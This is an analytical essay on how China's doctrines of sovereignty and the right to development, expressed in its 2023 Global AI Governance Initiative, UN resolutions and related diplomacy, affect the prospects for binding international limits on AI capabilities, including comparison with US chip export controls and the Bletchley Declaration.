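# Sovereignty and development in China's proposals for global AI governance, and the room they leave for binding limits on AI capabilities

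## What China means by sovereignty and development, and what a binding capability limit is

Since 2023 China has proposed its own programme for governing artificial intelligence (AI) internationally. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative) on 18 October 2023, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Action Plan) followed in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. That same month China proposed an intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and its founding states signed the agreement establishing it on 16 July 2026. All three link the risks of AI to national sovereignty, the development of poorer countries and the United Nations.

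Some scientists and political figures have called for an international prohibition on AI systems that can do certain dangerous things. Whether China could accept one depends a good deal on what Chinese diplomats mean by "sovereignty" and "development", terms they used in foreign policy long before anyone applied them to AI.

### Sovereignty, from the UN Charter to AI

Sovereignty is a state's right to govern its own territory and make its own laws without outside interference. Chinese officials cite the UN Charter for it more often than any other legal text. Article 2(1) bases the UN on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", so Tuvalu has the same legal standing as the United States. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council act against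 threats to peace. As a permanent member of the Council, China can veto such measures.

Article 2(7) restrains the UN itself. The matching rule between states, that none may interfere in another's affairs, comes mostly from custom and from later declarations. Neither rule stops a state from giving up some of its freedom by treaty. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, dealt with the point in 1923. Germany had refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a steamship with munitions for Poland, through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. German lawyers pleaded sovereignty. The judges answered that the right to enter into international engagements "is an attribute of State sovereignty", and Germany lost. An appeal to sovereignty is therefore a strong legal objection to a limit that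 outsiders impose, and a weak one to a limit that a state has negotiated and ratified itself. (Politically it may be strong in both cases.)

China states the doctrine in the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which Chinese leaders wrote into joint statements with India and Burma in 1954: mutual respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, mutual non-aggression, mutual non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. Asian and African governments built on them at the Bandung Conference in 1955, and they are now in China's constitution. On their seventieth anniversary, Xi (2024), in *Carrying Forward the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence*, called non-interference a "golden rule" and asked for respect for the "development paths and systems independently chosen" in each country. This last phrase, which is not in the Charter, extends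 protection from a country's territory to its economic and political model. But Xi also said that rights come with obligations and responsibilities, and he wanted international rules "made and observed by all countries". How much the principles restrain states by themselves is uncertain, since India and China fought a border war in 1962, eight years after their joint statement.

Chinese officials applied the idea of sovereignty to the internet well before they applied it to AI. Xinhua's *White paper on the Internet in China* (2010), a government statement, places the internet within Chinese territory under Chinese jurisdiction and asks other countries to respect China's "Internet sovereignty". Five years later, at a conference in Wuzhen, Xi (2015) derived this claim from the UN Charter in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*. He argued that sovereign equality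 covers all relations between states, including those in cyberspace. He concluded that each country may choose its own path of cyber development, model of regulation and internet policies, and may take part in international rule-making on an equal footing. Chinese research institutes later turned the claim into a list of rights. Their *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, published by China Daily (2024), defines such sovereignty as a state's "internal supremacy and external independence" over the infrastructure, organisations, behaviour and data in its territory.

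Much of this was a response to the United States. According to Creemers's *Common Destiny in Cyberspace*, American officials argued for a free and open internet under universal principles and for the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers and civil society share decisions with governments. Their Chinese opponents wanted states to coordinate through UN channels. Human rights groups complained that Xi was only trying to justify control at home, as DW's *China defends national sovereignty in cyberspace* (2015) reported. They had evidence for this, since the content forbidden in the 2010 white paper includes rumours, damage to the state's honour and "heretical or superstitious ideas". Still, the vocabulary has spread beyond China. *An attractive alternative?*, an academic article on Chinese cyber governance, notes that the European Union regards digital sovereignty as necessary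 to protect its own market.

In July 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs extended sovereignty to AI in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), a submission to a new permanent UN forum on how states behave in cyberspace. The paper sets out a right of all countries to choose their own paths of AI development and their own AI technologies, products and services. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University went further, saying in Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China's cyber governance stance hailed* (2026) that digital sovereignty aims to safeguard every nation's right to independent research and development. If sovereignty includes that right, an international limit on AI capabilities would directly conflict with it, because the limit would forbid some research and development.

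Xin is a scholar and does not speak for the ministry. The position paper also contains a proposal more favorable to capability limits. The ministry wants countries to promote "global standards and system for testing and assessing the risk levels" of large AI models, and nobody could apply a capability limit without such tests. But the ministry does not propose any prohibition for models that do badly in them.

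### The right to development

In Chinese diplomacy, development is a legal claim as well as an economic aim. The Senegalese jurist Keba M'Baye proposed a human right to development in 1972, African states recognised it in their regional human rights charter in 1981, and the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration on the Right to Development* in 1986. Article 1 entitles "every human person and all peoples" to participate in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. Article 3 gives states a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to it. The vote was 146 to 1 with eight abstentions, according to Subedi's legal commentary for the UN, also titled *Declaration on the Right to Development*. The United States voted against, and Britain, Japan and West Germany were among those that abstained. The declaration creates no binding obligation, and Subedi finds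 that governments still disagree about its meaning, within the developing world as well as between North and South.

Part of that disagreement is about who holds the right. The declaration makes the human person the "central subject" of development. Subedi allows that one can also read it as giving rights to states, since Article 2(3) gives them "the right and the duty" to make development policies. The Chinese government has adopted this wider reading. *The Right to Development* (2016), from China's State Council Information Office, assigns the right to each individual and equally to "the country, the nation and the entire population". It also ranks the right, with subsistence, among the "primary, basic human rights", although under the declaration's preamble, promoting some rights cannot justify denying others.

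Chinese diplomats have since softened the ranking a little. Xinhua's *China calls for stronger global cooperation to advance right to development* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative at the UN, called subsistence and development rights "of paramount importance" but asked in the same speech for equal weight on different types of rights. Chinese diplomats still assign the right to development to countries rather than persons. A month earlier, Sun had told a UN meeting that all countries have an equal right to pursue economic and social development (Zhang, *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development*, 2026). Applied to AI, this principle becomes the claim to equal development rights: every country, whatever its size or political system, has the same right to develop and use AI.

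In his speeches, Sun used the right to development to oppose "unilateral sanctions and long-arm jurisdiction" (applying one country's laws to conduct abroad) and to ask for faster technology transfer, so that poorer countries can close the "artificial intelligence divide". He also asked for a binding Convention on the Right to Development. Governments have been working on such a treaty since 2018, according to allAfrica's *Right to Development*. In December 2026 a Chinese foundation called for its rapid adoption in a think tank report, summarised in Xinhua's *Report highlights right to development, calls for global cooperation* (2026). Beijing plainly does not object in principle to binding law on development, but a development treaty would mostly require states to help one another and remove obstacles, whereas a capability limit would require them to stop doing something.

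The right to development also has supporters elsewhere in the Global South, the developing countries with which China counts itself. At the September meeting Burundi, speaking for the African Group, asked for the right's "meaningful operationalization". In Global Times' *China's development model 'invaluable lessons for Global South prosperity and human dignity'*, Abdel Latif Jamal Rachid, a former president of Iraq, hoped for an order in which development is no longer a privilege of a few nations. His remarks call for some caution because he made them to a state newspaper at a forum in Beijing, a concern that doesn't apply to the African Group's request.

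The 1986 declaration contains an argument for limits. In Article 7, the General Assembly asked states to do their utmost for "general and complete disarmament under effective international control" and to spend the resources this frees on development, above all in developing countries. The parallel with AI is imperfect because a country can give up missiles without losing anything its hospitals need, while a general-purpose AI model that can write attack software may also be the one that doctors and engineers want to use. So for a government that takes the right to development seriously, it matters a great deal how narrowly a capability limit is drawn and what access to safer systems comes with it.

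### The American chip controls

The complaints about sanctions and long-arm jurisdiction stem from a particular dispute over US export controls on AI chips. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, published rules restricting the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that passed thresholds for both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips (600 gigabytes per second). The rules also covered chipmaking machines and the help that American citizens could give to Chinese chip factories. They applied even to certain chips that foreign firms made abroad with American technology.

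The American chip designer Nvidia responded by making versions for China that kept most of the computing performance but had a lower data speed. The bureau dropped the data-speed test on 17 October 2023 to close this loophole, one day before Xi announced the Initiative. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, to the controls. In 2025 the Trump administration first required a licence for Nvidia's weaker H20 chip, then relented. That December, the president said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

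American officials justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced computing to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to abuse human rights. They described the controls as "a small yard with a high fence", meaning strict limits on a few critical technologies. Chinese officials saw the controls as an attempt to hold the country back. They could point to Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, who said in September 2022 that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In his 2024 speech, Xi said that "small yard with high fences" and decoupling run counter to history.

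The dispute bears on capability limits because the chip rules are already a sort of capability limit. They set a numerical threshold in law, with penalties for violations. But the United States wrote them for use against China, which had no say in them, and American laboratories face no equivalent restriction. A Chinese official who hears an American propose a ceiling on AI training may well suspect that it, too, is meant to hold China back. The suspicion is understandable, but it does not settle whether a ceiling that bound both countries equally would serve China.

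### Set phrases, and one ambiguous word

Chinese texts on AI refer constantly to three earlier proposals by Xi. The Global Development Initiative (2021) is a programme of funding and projects in developing countries. By Sun's count, it has mobilised more than 23 billion dollars. The Global Security Initiative (2022) is a set of principles for security among states, based on the idea that no country can be safe at the expense of others. The Global Civilization Initiative (2023) is an appeal for tolerance and mutual learning between civilisations. A fourth, the Global Governance Initiative, followed in 2025. It covers international institutions in general and is easy to confuse with the AI Initiative of 2023.

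"Extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" is the standard English translation of a six-character Chinese slogan, *gongshang gongjian gongxiang*. It means that all countries should discuss the rules, help build what follows from them and share the gains. Xi explained it in 2024 by saying that world affairs should not be "dictated by those with more muscles". In practice the formula favours consensus, which gives small countries a voice but also lets any determined objector, including China, delay decisions.

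The word *anquan* is harder to interpret because it covers both safety (freedom from accidents) and security (protection from enemies and disorder). Xi used it at Wuzhen when he compared security and development to "the two wings of a bird", and it appears in the Chinese name of the Global Security Initiative. A translator has to pick one English word each time. Western readers associate "AI safety" with models that escape human control, and "AI security" with hackers, spies or, in a Chinese setting, threats to the political order. An official who agrees to reduce *anquan* risks may mean any of these, so agreement on the word is poor evidence of agreement on the danger. Readers can tell which risk the drafters meant only from the surrounding sentences.

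*The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper*, which the Chinese government published in February 2023, does not call for a ban or treaty on AI, though it supports such measures in other fields. It backs the "complete prohibition and thorough destruction" of weapons of mass destruction and a legal instrument on arms control in outer space. For AI, it proposes "governance frameworks, standards and norms based on extensive consensus". Its English version uses the term "AI security governance" throughout but does not list the risks.

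### What would count as a binding capability limit

A capability limit is a rule against building, training or releasing AI systems that can do certain things or exceed a certain scale. For example, a group of states could agree to forbid the release of any model that, with its safeguards switched off, can break into a well-defended computer network from start to finish without human help. The ban would apply even if the developer had good intentions and honest customers.

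A capability limit differs from rules on content and rules on use. The 2010 Chinese list of banned material is a content rule: it governs what people may produce and spread. The foreign ministry's position paper has a rule on use, that no country shall sabotage another's critical infrastructure through cyber means. A state could own a model able to shut down a foreign power grid and still obey that rule, as long as it didn't attack the grid. Content rules can also differ from country to country without much harm to neighbours, so they are easy to reconcile with sovereignty. Capability limits are harder to leave to each country, because once one country lets a dangerous model out, people everywhere else can copy it or reach it over the internet.

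To bind in practice as well as on paper, a capability limit needs four things.

1. **A defined threshold.** Everyone has to know which systems fall under the rule. Drafters can use a test of what the model does, as in the example, or a measure of scale such as the number of calculations in its training. Regulators can check scale before training starts, but it is a crude stand-in, because better methods let smaller training runs reach the same abilities. A test looks at the ability itself, but only once the model exists, and testers may miss what a cleverer user later finds.
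2. **A legal duty.** States have to accept the rule in a form that obliges them, as a treaty in force does and a declaration does not. They must then impose it on the companies and laboratories under their jurisdiction.
3. **Verification.** The parties need some means of checking on one another: reports, monitoring of large computing centres, inspections. Here the friction with sovereignty is greatest, since foreign inspectors would have to look into facilities that governments regard as commercial and military secrets.
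4. **A consequence for breach.** Something has to follow when a state breaks the rule, whether loss of access to shared technology, suspension from a body or referral to the Security Council. For China, as for the other four permanent members, a referral would carry little threat, because each can veto any enforcement measure against itself.

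## The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023

Xi announced the Initiative in Beijing at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. It took up two sentences of a long speech about railways, ports and loans. The speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023), listed eight steps that China would take for its partners. The Initiative came under the fifth, on science and technology, alongside a promise to increase the number of joint laboratories to 100. Xi also opposed unilateral sanctions, economic coercion and decoupling, and the full text of the Initiative repeats these objections.

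*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) summarized the initiative's "core components" that day, listing equality between countries, testing by risk level, a UN institution and help for developing countries. It left out the proposal on national sovereignty and the passages on human control and military AI. A press summary is weak evidence of priorities, but the ministry evidently preferred to talk about development to this audience.

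Other governments acknowledged the Initiative but made no commitments under it. According to China Daily, the forum's closing statement noted that China had put the Initiative forward. Five days after the launch, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, sent the text to the Secretary-General. His *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) transmits the Initiative "for your reference" and asks for it to be circulated as a General Assembly document. Any member state can request circulation, which does not require a vote.

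### Before the launch, and around it

Zhang (2023) had presented most of the Initiative's ideas three months earlier, at a Security Council meeting on AI on 18 July. *Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* proposed five principles: ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, openness and inclusiveness, and peaceful use. The remarks were blunter than the Initiative. Zhang wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" and the international community to ensure that machines do not kill autonomously. He also asked leading technology companies to avoid "developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences".

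This last request is closer to a capability limit than anything in the Initiative, because it covers development as well as use. The Initiative kept none of the three requests. It contains a general requirement of human control and a call for prudence in military AI. An ambassador can speak more freely than a president announcing an initiative, so the omissions may reflect ordinary caution rather than a change of mind.

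The Initiative kept China's earlier complaint against the United States. In July, Zhang had accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" and maliciously obstructing the technological development of others. Huang's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* traces the complaint to a paper on AI ethics that China submitted in Geneva in November 2022, a month after the first American chip controls. In that paper, China also asked for regulation suited to "national conditions".

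The Initiative's language on obstruction was nearly a year old when Xi spoke, so it did not originate as a reply to the United States' tightening of those controls the day before. State media still connected the two. The headline of Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published within hours of the speech, contrasts China's "open approach" with a "US blockade". China's Commerce Ministry condemned the new rules the same day.

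Two weeks later, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Huang thinks the initiative's launch helped China set the tone before the summit. That seems plausible, although the forum where China launched it marked the tenth anniversary of the Belt and Road and would have taken place that autumn anyway.

### The eleven proposals, in Chinese and English

The English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), fits on two pages. After three introductory paragraphs come eleven proposals without numbers or headings. In short, they ask governments and developers to:

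1. develop AI for human wellbeing, while protecting society and people's rights and interests;
2. respect the sovereignty and laws of other countries when supplying AI to them, and refrain from using AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in their affairs;
3. use AI for good, keep it out of the hands of terrorists and organised criminals, and be prudent with military AI;
4. respect every country's equal right to develop and use AI, share knowledge and open-source technology, and neither form exclusive groups nor put up barriers;
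5. test and manage AI by level of risk, and keep it under human control;
6. protect privacy and personal data by law;
7. avoid bias and discrimination;
8. put ethics first, with guidelines, reviews and clear responsibilities;
9. build international agreement gradually and by consensus, with respect for differences in national policy;
10. develop technology that helps to govern AI;
11. give developing countries more voice and more help, and discuss an international AI institution within the UN framework.

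Proposals 6 to 8 would fit in almost any Western code of AI ethics. Most of the political content is in proposals 2, 4, 5, 9 and 11, where the Chinese version (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023) is in places more specific than the English.

| Proposal | Chinese text, translated literally | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Suppliers should obey other countries' laws and "accept the jurisdiction" of those laws (接受他国法律管辖) | Suppliers should "strictly abide by their laws" |
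| 2 | Opposes using "advantages in AI technology" (技术优势) to manipulate opinion | Opposes "using AI technologies" to do so |
| 4 | Opposes groups that "maliciously obstruct" (恶意阻挠) other countries' AI development | Opposes groups that "obstruct" it |
| 4 | Opposes "maliciously cutting off" (恶意阻断) the supply chain | Opposes "disrupting" it |
| 11 | "Actively supports" (积极支持) discussing an institution | "We support discussions" |

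The word "maliciously" matters most for a capability limit. If a group of states agreed to keep a dangerous capability from everyone, including themselves, they could answer under the Chinese wording that they were obstructing others for safety and without malice. The English wording gives them no such defence, and diplomats at the UN work from the English, which Zhang submitted as the original. But one shouldn't rely heavily on a single adverb, because Chinese officials use "malicious" as a term of abuse more than as a legal test, and the American government, which says its chip rules protect national security, would deny malice too.

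In the first proposal, the English version has developers "ensuring social security", which could be misread as a reference to pensions. The Chinese phrase, *shehui anquan*, means the security of society, or public order. Elsewhere, Huang notes that the official English uses "security" where earlier statements used "safety", and suggests that Beijing may be moving towards more practical concerns. But the Chinese word is *anquan* in both cases, so the change could just as well be a translator's choice. The context is a better guide to which sense is meant. The third proposal concerns danger from terrorists and criminal gangs, while the fifth concerns systems that people cannot explain, predict or control.

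### Sovereignty, equality and the UN

Under the Initiative, AI suppliers have a duty to respect the sovereignty of the countries they serve. A Chinese firm that sells a chatbot in Brazil would have to follow Brazilian law, and an American firm that wants Chinese users would have to accept Chinese censorship. The Initiative also says that AI can endanger sovereignty through disinformation, manipulation of public opinion and interference in a country's "social systems and social order". Huang compares this passage to the fear of losing control that Chinese policymakers expressed after the release of ChatGPT. Critics of Beijing see such language as a threat to individuals. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes a state-centred concept of governance that constrains individual rights and could spread abroad along with Chinese AI systems.

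Both halves of the proposal are rules on how AI is supplied and used, and they protect the receiving country. The proposal does not include the right to choose one's own path of AI development, which the foreign ministry set out in its 2026 position paper. A supporter of limits on AI capabilities could even use the proposal to argue that if a model built in one country can shut down another's power grid, what the first country allows its laboratories to build affects the second country's sovereignty.

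In *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (2024), a collection of Chinese essays on the Initiative, Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences says that each country's AI policy falls within its sovereign jurisdiction. But Lang also regards preventing risk as the Initiative's main purpose and wants countries to combine their policies into a unified standard. A state can hold both views if it helps write the standard.

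The fourth proposal claims equal development rights for all countries, regardless of "size, strength, or social system". It also states China's opposition to obstacles to those rights, including drawing ideological lines, forming exclusive groups, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

An "equal" right to develop AI could mean that every country is equally free to take AI as far as it can, in which case any limit on capabilities infringes the right. It could also mean that every country must live under the same rules, which is compatible with a limit that applies to all. The drafters did not choose between these meanings, though the eleventh proposal asks for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", and "equal rules" favours the second.

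At the very end of the initiative, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", which commits it to take part in talks. The institution would "coordinate efforts" on major issues, but the text includes no power to license, inspect or forbid. In July Zhang had supported a "central coordinating role" for the UN, but the October text omits "central". Huang points out that developing nations are in control at the UN, unlike in the G7 or the OECD. They do have a majority in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on AI would not be binding.

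### What "equal rights" is for

Most Western analysts take the equality claim to be aimed at American export controls. The Chinese vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, repeated it almost word for word at Bletchley, as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this as an allusion to the chip rules and thought the complaint had some basis. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes him as saying that the United States had "declared something close to economic war on China", particularly on AI.

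Much in the record supports him. The complaint about obstruction first appeared a month after the first chip rules. Zhang repeated it in July, apparently referring to the United States without naming it, and state media made it explicit at the launch. The same reading was still current in 2026, when Xi made a similar appeal for openness and the law professor Henry Gao remarked in The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026) that China wants access to foreign models, chips and talent "because that is what it needs at this stage". On this view, developing countries serve as an audience for the appeal. Wong writes in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China is gaining diplomatic ground among them with "lofty rhetoric", while the United States remains wary of multilateral forums.

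Yet developing states had made the claim themselves, in much the same words, a month before Xi did. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, met in Cuba in September 2023 with China taking part. In G77 and China's *Havana Declaration on Current Development Challenges* (2023), heads of state and government "reject technological monopolies and other unfair practices", according to the text printed by China Daily. They also objected to unilateral coercive measures, which they said "severely impede" science and innovation in developing countries, according to the text published by Agência Gov, the Brazilian government's news service. The Initiative uses both phrases, "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures".

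The declaration is not fully independent evidence, since China took part in the summit and Cuba, the host, has been under an American embargo for six decades. But the bloc has also pressed for technology transfer in talks that were not about China's access to chips. During negotiations on the UN's Pact for the Future, the G77 and China called the caveats on technology transfer in one draft "unacceptable". The resentment also extends beyond governments that have disputes with Washington. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Havana summit that rules for new technologies "cannot just be written by the wealthy and the privileged", as UN News reported in *Guterres urges G77 and China to champion multilateralism 'rooted in equality'* (2023).

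The chip controls also reach beyond China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the October rules extended the licence requirement, with a presumption of refusal, to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo. Because Washington had reports of chips reaching restricted buyers through third countries, the rules also required a licence for exports to some other countries, though officials would normally grant it. A government on either list has its own reason to dislike unilateral controls, even if it cares little about Chinese chipmakers.

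The phrase therefore combines two claims, made by people who want different things. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contrasts advanced countries, which concentrate on frontier breakthroughs, competitive advantage and security risks, with developing countries, which want access, training and applications that suit local needs. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes developing countries as disadvantaged in education, research capacity and infrastructure. Most of these countries would lose little from a ban on the most dangerous systems, provided that they also received safer systems and the means to use them. China would give up much more, because it could build the banned systems, or hopes to.

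China might still gain from accepting a limit on AI capabilities. In late 2023 its best-known chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, trailed ChatGPT, so a limit set slightly above the best existing model would have stopped American companies first. Drexel told Henshall that if Chinese leaders decided export controls made it infeasible to keep up, they might push for stricter international safety measures to slow the Americans down. That motive would be self-interested, but some limits in other fields have also rested on self-interest.

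### What a capability limit could build on

The Initiative's clause on human control comes closest to setting a limit on AI capabilities. Developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and "always" allows no exceptions, so they can't comply if they build a kind of system that nobody knows how to control. Xi was still raising the issue in July 2026, when he asked for measures "to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

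The clause has two weaknesses. It names no authority to decide when control is in doubt, which leaves the judgement to the developer. It also covers only the loss of human control, so it does not restrict a model that breaks into computer networks whenever its operator asks. The Initiative addresses that danger only in its third proposal, on cooperation against terrorists, extremists and criminal groups, which deals with the user rather than the model.

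Testing by risk level could supply the threshold that a limit needs. Wu asked for such a system again at Bletchley, as RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) reported. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a comparison of American and Chinese documents, cites the clause when it discusses Chinese interest in international cooperation on risk. A scale of risk can have a top level at which the system is forbidden. But the drafters name no levels, list no dangerous capabilities and do not say whether countries would test together or each for itself. (The proposal goes on to "tiered and category-based management", after which the editor of Huang's article inserted "whatever that means!")

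The Initiative refers to AI that others can review, monitor and trace, which is promising for verification. The first of the Chinese terms, *ke shenhe*, is close to "auditable". Inspectors will need such systems whatever a future treaty contains, because they cannot check what nobody has recorded. But the phrase appears in a sentence about research and development entities, and the most likely auditor is each country's own regulator. No clause mentions foreign inspectors or reports between states.

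Under the military clause, all countries, "especially major countries", should adopt a prudent and responsible "attitude" toward the research, development and application of military AI. It is the only clause that expects more of powerful states than of others. Because it includes research and development, it covers more than battlefield use. Its weakness is that no state can verify another's attitude.

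### What stands in the way

The ninth proposal is the least favourable to a binding limit on AI capabilities. In it, China calls for decisions by consensus, a gradual approach and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Consensus can delay a limit but does not rule one out, and a rule that every state has accepted best fits China's idea of sovereignty. The gradual approach may be the greater practical difficulty, because it suits standards, which experts can revise every few years, better than a prohibition that must be in force before anyone trains the system in question. But the fifth proposal asks for "rapid and effective response", so China saw some need for speed, at least in managing risks that testing has revealed.

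Respect for national differences conflicts more directly with a capability limit, because the limit fails for everyone if one country allows the release of a dangerous model.

In the fourth proposal, China calls for making AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms", a call Wu repeated at Bletchley. This is another obstacle to binding limits, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them and the release can't be undone. Limiting the release of the most capable models would require an exception to this principle, which the Initiative does not include.

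The Global AI Governance Initiative sets no penalty for states that break the rules, and its objection to unilateral coercive measures would exclude the penalty that states can impose most easily. States could still impose collective penalties, since a measure that all parties agreed on in advance is not unilateral. However, cutting an offender off from shared technology would be awkward for China, which opposes groups formed to obstruct other countries' AI.

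The Initiative also creates no legal duties. Its introduction ends with "we would like to suggest", and nearly every proposal uses "should". States can turn these suggestions into a treaty, but China's record with voluntary texts is a reason not to treat them as commitments. Huang notes that in 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance, a pledge that would have banned its own practices.

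A memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, offers a more hopeful reading, listing the Initiative among signs that China wants to coordinate. It quotes the passages on technology for governance and on a UN institution, together with Zhang's remarks about a "runaway wild horse" and a stop button. The quotations are genuine, but the memo omits the equality claim, the ninth proposal, and the sentence right after the one about the wild horse, in which Zhang asks that countries be allowed governance systems "in line with their own national conditions". The memo is good evidence that Chinese officials worry about control and are willing to talk, but it doesn't establish what they would sign.

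### The declaration China signed at Bletchley

On 1 November 2023, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration is more specific about danger than the Initiative. It singles out highly capable general-purpose models, mentions cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. It also places a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the companies that build such models. The Initiative, which Xi had launched two weeks earlier, contains none of this, so it doesn't show the full range of AI risks that Beijing has acknowledged.

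The Bletchley Declaration goes no further than China's initiative on limits. Its signatories promised research, safety testing and further meetings, and they agreed that countries may classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This wording, which the American and British governments also signed, is close to the respect for differences in China's ninth proposal. No major power offered a binding limit in 2023 for China to accept or refuse.

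Observers disagreed about how much the signature mattered. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Henshall that rivals can cooperate on a shared danger without improving their overall relations, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Drexel doubted this. He said American diplomats had tried to separate climate, space debris and biological risks from the wider rivalry, but in their experience China kept treating such issues as secondary to its contest with the United States.

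## China's capacity-building resolution and the new UN bodies on AI

China's first large step at the UN after the Initiative concerned development. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese draft on AI capacity-building, meaning the training, infrastructure, data and technology that a country needs to develop, use and govern AI. Fu Cong, by then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Assembly that most people, especially in developing countries, had yet to gain real access to AI, as China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) reported. More than 140 of the 193 member states co-sponsored the draft, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), and no government asked for a vote.

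### The Chinese resolution and its American predecessor

Most of the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) lists help that richer countries might give. The Assembly encourages them to offer training, technical assistance, joint research laboratories and technology transfer, but does not require them to. It also calls on the "international community" to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Technology transfer takes place "on mutually agreed terms", a stock UN phrase that leaves the owner free to refuse. The Secretary-General had to prepare a follow-up report "within existing resources", meaning without new money.

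The text is much milder than the Initiative. It does not contain the word "sovereignty". Member states "should enjoy equal opportunities", rather than equal rights, in designing, developing and using AI, and they should respect intellectual property. The text replaces China's attack on unilateral coercive measures with only a concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hold AI back. American officials could accept that sentence because they regard their chip rules as lawful.

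The states agreed that improper or malicious design and use of AI "could pose potential risks and challenges". Both "could" and "potential" weaken this statement, and it names no specific danger, although a later paragraph encourages states to counteract racism, discrimination and other algorithmic bias. One passage goes further than the Initiative, which promotes open-source AI without reservation. In it, governments note the potential risks of open models as well as their benefits, and the Assembly encourages them to consider both before scaling up open-source AI. The resolution does not cover military AI.

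The United States had already led an earlier resolution on AI, 78/265, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024, also without a vote. More than 120 other states backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. By the UN's account of the meeting, the American delegate introduced it by speaking of AI's many existential challenges. The Chinese drafters reused whole phrases from the American-led resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), but left out most of its content on safety.

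| Matter | US-led resolution 78/265 | Chinese resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | Help for developing countries to build and use AI |
| Dangers | A list that includes discrimination, loss of privacy, accidents and malicious actors | "Potential risks and challenges", and algorithmic bias |
| Testing | Encourages testing before deployment and the reporting of incidents | Mentions testing only as a stage in the life of an AI system |
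| Prohibitions | Calls on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | None |
| Role of the UN | "Uniquely contributes" to global consensus on safe AI | "Central and coordinating role" in development cooperation |
| Military AI | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

The closest thing to a prohibition in either resolution is therefore in the American one, which calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that they can't operate in line with human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. This provision covers only use and isn't legally binding. But China let the resolution pass without a vote, so Beijing can evidently tolerate a non-binding call for countries to stop using certain systems.

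The last difference is the most surprising, because China is the leading advocate of UN centrality, the position that the UN should be the main channel for global AI governance. Its own resolution gives the UN a "central" role only in development cooperation, whereas American diplomats in 2024 credited the UN with a unique contribution to agreement on safe AI, a view their successors soon reversed.

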